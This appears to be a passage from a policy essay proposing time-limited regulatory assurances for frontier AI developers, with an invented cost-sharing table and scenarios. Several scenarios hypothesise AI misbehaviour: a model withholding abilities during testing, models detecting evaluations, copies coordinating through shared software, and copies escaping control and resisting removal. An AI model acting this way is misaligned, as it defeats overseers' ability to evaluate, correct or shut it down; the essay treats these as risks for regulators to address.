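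The first agreement went to ElizaChat, which makes a mental wellness app for teenagers. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*, the company must refer severe cases to trusted adults, and has 30 days to fix the problem if the app offers therapy that requires a licence. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* reports later agreements on dental diagnosis and prescription refills, and notes that such agreements can also include user compensation and fines.

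According to the Better Utah Institute, Utah added a "joint interpretation agreement" in 2026, in which a company and the relevant agencies clarify how existing law applies to a particular AI technology. OpenAI might have avoided its dispute over the wording of its safety framework if it could have settled the meaning with a regulator beforehand. Utah's agreements concern small products and mostly relax the rules, so they do not prove that the same approach would work for frontier models, but they show that a legislature can authorise brief, conditional assurances without giving up its general rules.

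### An illustrative assurance

Suppose a legislature combined these devices in the following way. The arrangement and all its figures are invented for illustration.

A developer submits a safety plan to a regulator, which publishes it for comment and approves it if it is adequate. The approval lasts 24 months, during which the regulator can add to the developer's duties only on the terms below. In return, the developer lets outside evaluators test its unreleased models and reports serious incidents within 72 hours. Every model it releases must go through the plan's tests.

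| Event | What the regulator can require | Who pays | Developer's limit over 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseen: the plan names the event and the response | The stated response, by the stated deadline | Developer | $20 million, the total cost of the listed responses |
| Foreseeable, but the plan specifies no response | New duties related to the event | Developer up to its limit, then the public | $30 million |
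| Unforeseen | New duties that the regulator shows to be necessary | Developer 60% up to its limit, the public the rest | $30 million |
| Grave danger | Anything the law allows, at once | Developer | None, because the cover ends |

The developer will spend at most $80 million on additional duties unless a grave danger arises. This limit applies to audited spending because forecasts of compliance costs are unreliable. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Evidence-First Regulation* (2026) cites a review of thirteen environmental regulations, which found that firms complied with nearly 70% of them in ways the agency had not anticipated.

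If the developer and the regulator disagree about whether an event was foreseeable, an independent panel decides within 30 days. The new duty applies in the meantime, and the panel's decision affects only who pays. Under No Surprises, the same classification determined what the Services could require, and a landowner owed nothing for a hazard the planners had overlooked. Here the developer owes the first $30 million. The developer still has some reason to leave a hazard out of its plan if the response would cost more than that, so the regulator must be willing to reject incomplete plans.

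When a tighter rule is a true surprise, the developer pays 60% of its cost so that it still has a reason to build safely. In the earlier choice between a fast design and a guarded one, the guarded design was more profitable only if the developer bore more than about 56% of that cost.

Requiring the regulator to prove its case could encourage a developer to hide evidence, so under this arrangement a developer that conceals relevant evidence loses its protection. If a developer discovers its own violation, reports it promptly and corrects it, it faces a lower penalty. This is similar to the safe harbours in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which exclude certain serious or bad-faith cases.

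### A model crosses a capability threshold

The plan includes a test that scores, from 0 to 100, how much a model helps untrained people with tasks relevant to biological weapons. A score of 20 is the yellow level and 40 is the red level. Scores have been doubling every six months, so the yellow level should give about six months' warning before the red level.

In month 5 a new model scores 22. The plan requires the developer to test every month instead of every quarter and to prepare stronger filters, which costs $2 million. In month 10 the next model scores 37, plus or minus 5 points, so its true score could be as high as 42. The plan treats a threshold as crossed unless the developer can rule that out, so the developer has 14 days to install the filters and limit the model to vetted customers, which costs another $9 million. The developer has now spent $11 million of the $20 million it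 had planned for, without any negotiation.

The provision for uncertain results matters because such results are common. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further evaluation would show the models had crossed a threshold. Under the plan, the developer can pay for a more precise test. If that reduces the margin to 2 points, the highest plausible score is 39 and the restrictions end. The plan can also loosen duties, for instance by returning to quarterly tests if scores stay below 20 for a year.

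Many company frameworks leave the response less certain. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company a score of 25% for its policy on halting development. The company had promised to pause "when necessary" but did not say what would make a pause necessary.

An exact threshold gives the developer a reason to train its model to the test. To make this harder, an outside evaluator keeps some of the questions secret and replaces them regularly. If the model does much worse on the secret questions than on the published ones, the secret score counts. The developer can still plan, because it knows what the test measures and what follows from each score. But the developer could also withhold the model's best abilities during testing, and the secret questions would not reveal this, so the plan also needs evidence from actual use.

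### A required test proves unreliable

In month 12, outside researchers show that cheap retraining defeats the test, as in the earlier example of the developer that built its safety programme around SB 53. When the regulator approved the plan, everyone knew that a test might fail, but nobody could specify the replacement. The event is therefore foreseeable but unspecified.

An independent evaluator first reproduces the finding within ten days, so that a rival cannot disrupt the developer with a weak study. The regulator then orders a better test. The developer pays the full $12 million for it, which leaves $18 million under its limit. If the second test also fails in month 20 and a third costs $25 million, the developer pays the remaining $18 million and the public pays $7 million.

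The plan also has to cover the 60 days before the new test is ready. A trigger cannot work if its test is unsound, for example because models detect that they are being tested. Until the developer has a reliable result, the plan treats the model as if it had reached the red level. It does the same if evaluators have to suspend testing for safety reasons.

This default could be the most expensive part of the arrangement. If restricting the model costs the developer $1 million a day in sales, it loses $60 million in 60 days, twice its spending limit for this kind of event. O'Keefe and Frazier distinguish the cost of complying with a rule from the opportunities a company loses by complying, and the limits in this illustration cover only compliance costs. Covering lost sales as well would oblige the public to pay a company for not selling a model that might be dangerous. The developer can reduce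 the risk by keeping a second, different test ready, a precaution a regulator would want it to take.

### A new kind of incident

Some incidents have no planned response only because nobody has written one. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) found that current company policies have no explicit triggers for several scenarios. In one, a cyberattack disrupts safety procedures in biological laboratories. In another, a model copies itself out of the developer's control but fails to improve itself, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is. Once researchers have published such scenarios, a plan can include responses to them, and a developer can hardly call them unforeseen.

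Suppose that in month 16, copies of the model working for unrelated customers begin leaving instructions for one another in shared software, a problem nobody had described when the regulator approved the plan. As a result, the scheduling systems of two hospitals fail, but no patient is harmed.

The regulator immediately orders the developer to isolate the copies from one another, then has 30 days to publish its case for the order. As with a nuclear backfit, the regulator must show that the measure substantially improves safety and that the improvement justifies the cost. If it fails, the order lapses and the regulator reimburses the developer. If it succeeds and the work costs $40 million, the developer pays $24 million and the public pays $16 million.

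As in the earlier reimbursement example, the public's share needs a reserve large enough for a fault that affects every developer at once. With ten developers under the same cover, the reserve must be $160 million.

Now suppose investigators find the copies spreading to computers the developer does not control and interfering with attempts to remove them. The regulator declares a grave danger, which the statute defines as a credible risk of mass deaths or of losing control of a model. The cover ends at once, and the regulator can order the developer to shut the model down.

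If officials could make this declaration too easily, the cover would give developers little protection. Officials must therefore publish their reasons within seven days, leaving out dangerous details, and a court reviews the evidence within 30 days. If the court finds no grave danger, the cover resumes and the developer recovers what it spent on compliance. The shutdown remains in force during the review because a wrongly suspended model can return to service, but the harm from a real danger may be permanent.

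When the developer applies for its next 24 months, its plan must include a response to this incident. Some surprises from one period therefore become foreseen events in the next. Under long habitat permits, this could happen only after decades.

### Would the arrangement repeat the old failures?

The part of the plan for foreseen events has the clear objectives, monitoring, thresholds and responses that courts found missing from many adaptive plans. The part for foreseeable but unspecified events would lack a response if the failure of a test led only to a discussion about a new test, as in the rejected plan for the delta smelt. The red-level restrictions prevent this because they apply until the regulator and the developer have something better. Nobody can write a response to unforeseen events in advance, so the public has to rely on the regulator's power to issue immediate orders.

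Judges might not demand any of this from an AI regulator unless its statute imposed a specific duty comparable to the ban on jeopardy. For example, the statute could allow the regulator to approve a plan only if it makes catastrophic harm unlikely, which would give courts a standard for rejecting vague plans.

The arrangement also has to avoid a problem with habitat plans, where the money for additional measures might not exist. The legislature could place $160 million in a reserve before the regulator grants any cover, and bar new cover whenever the reserve falls below the required level. If the money still ran out, the developer would have to carry out the safety measure anyway and then claim the public's share from the government, so the shortage would delay only the reimbursement.

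Taxpayers may object to insuring some of the world's richest companies, so the legislature could finance the reserve through a levy on covered developers, who would then be insuring one another. Ten developers would each contribute $16 million and would get back any unspent money.

Close negotiation between a regulator and a few large companies creates a risk of capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which proposes an early-warning system for frontier AI, would limit this risk with cooling-off periods, panels of several kinds of stakeholder, and technical experts within the regulator. A cooling-off period would stop an official from joining a company soon after approving its plan. Publishing the plans and letting outside researchers demand a review would also help, because a captured regulator could not simply ignore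 the evidence.

The cover might also favour established companies, which can afford to write a long plan and, once covered, face a more certain future than newcomers without cover. A standard plan that small developers can adopt would reduce this advantage. The spending limits could also depend on revenue. A limit of 1% of annual revenue would be $30 million for a company earning $3 billion and $5 million for one earning $500 million. But the public would then pay more for the smaller company's safeguards, even if its model was just as dangerous.

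### What could an agency do now?

American agencies could adopt the scheduled reviews without new legislation. The GW Regulatory Studies Center proposes that an agency adopting a rule separate what it can reasonably estimate, what it can learn only by observation and what depends on value judgements. The agency would then publish a plan for measuring what it has to learn and set review dates. Existing authority is sufficient because these reviews would not bind the agency to change anything.

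The US Environmental Protection Agency has reviewed its air quality standards in a structured way for five decades, which shows that this approach can last. But those reviews follow the calendar rather than responding to events, and they rest on statutory powers that most agencies lack. For AI, a review date set two years ahead should be a deadline, with an earlier review if a model fails a required test or a new kind of incident occurs.

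From January 2027, New York's Department of Financial Services could probably use its new rulemaking powers to publish triggers, set normal transition periods and explain what evidence it would need before adding a duty. It could also add sunset dates to technical requirements. In December 2025 the NRC proposed conditional sunset dates for several of its regulations in response to an executive order, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO*.

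The European Commission could announce which measurements would lead it to revise its computing threshold. Its AI Office could state in each commitment decision whether a failed safeguard would reopen the case. California has no agency with comparable powers over safety frameworks, but developers there could add exact triggers and responses to their frameworks now.

The rest of the arrangement needs legislation. An agency cannot promise money that the legislature has not provided. It would need clear authority to approve individual plans, limit what it may later demand from one company, or shut down a model in an emergency. A statute would also have to make the cover binding on the agency's future leaders, who could otherwise change a published policy after explaining their reasons.

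No statute can stop a later legislature from repealing the protection it gives developers. The best safeguard against repeal is a contract in which the government agrees to pay if it changes the terms, like the agreements with savings institutions that the Supreme Court enforced in *Winstar*. The short term also helps, because a 24-month federal promise spans only one congressional election, while a 30-year habitat permit spans fifteen. A state could make the same contract, but Congress could still override the state's rules and impose federal duties that the contract did not limit.
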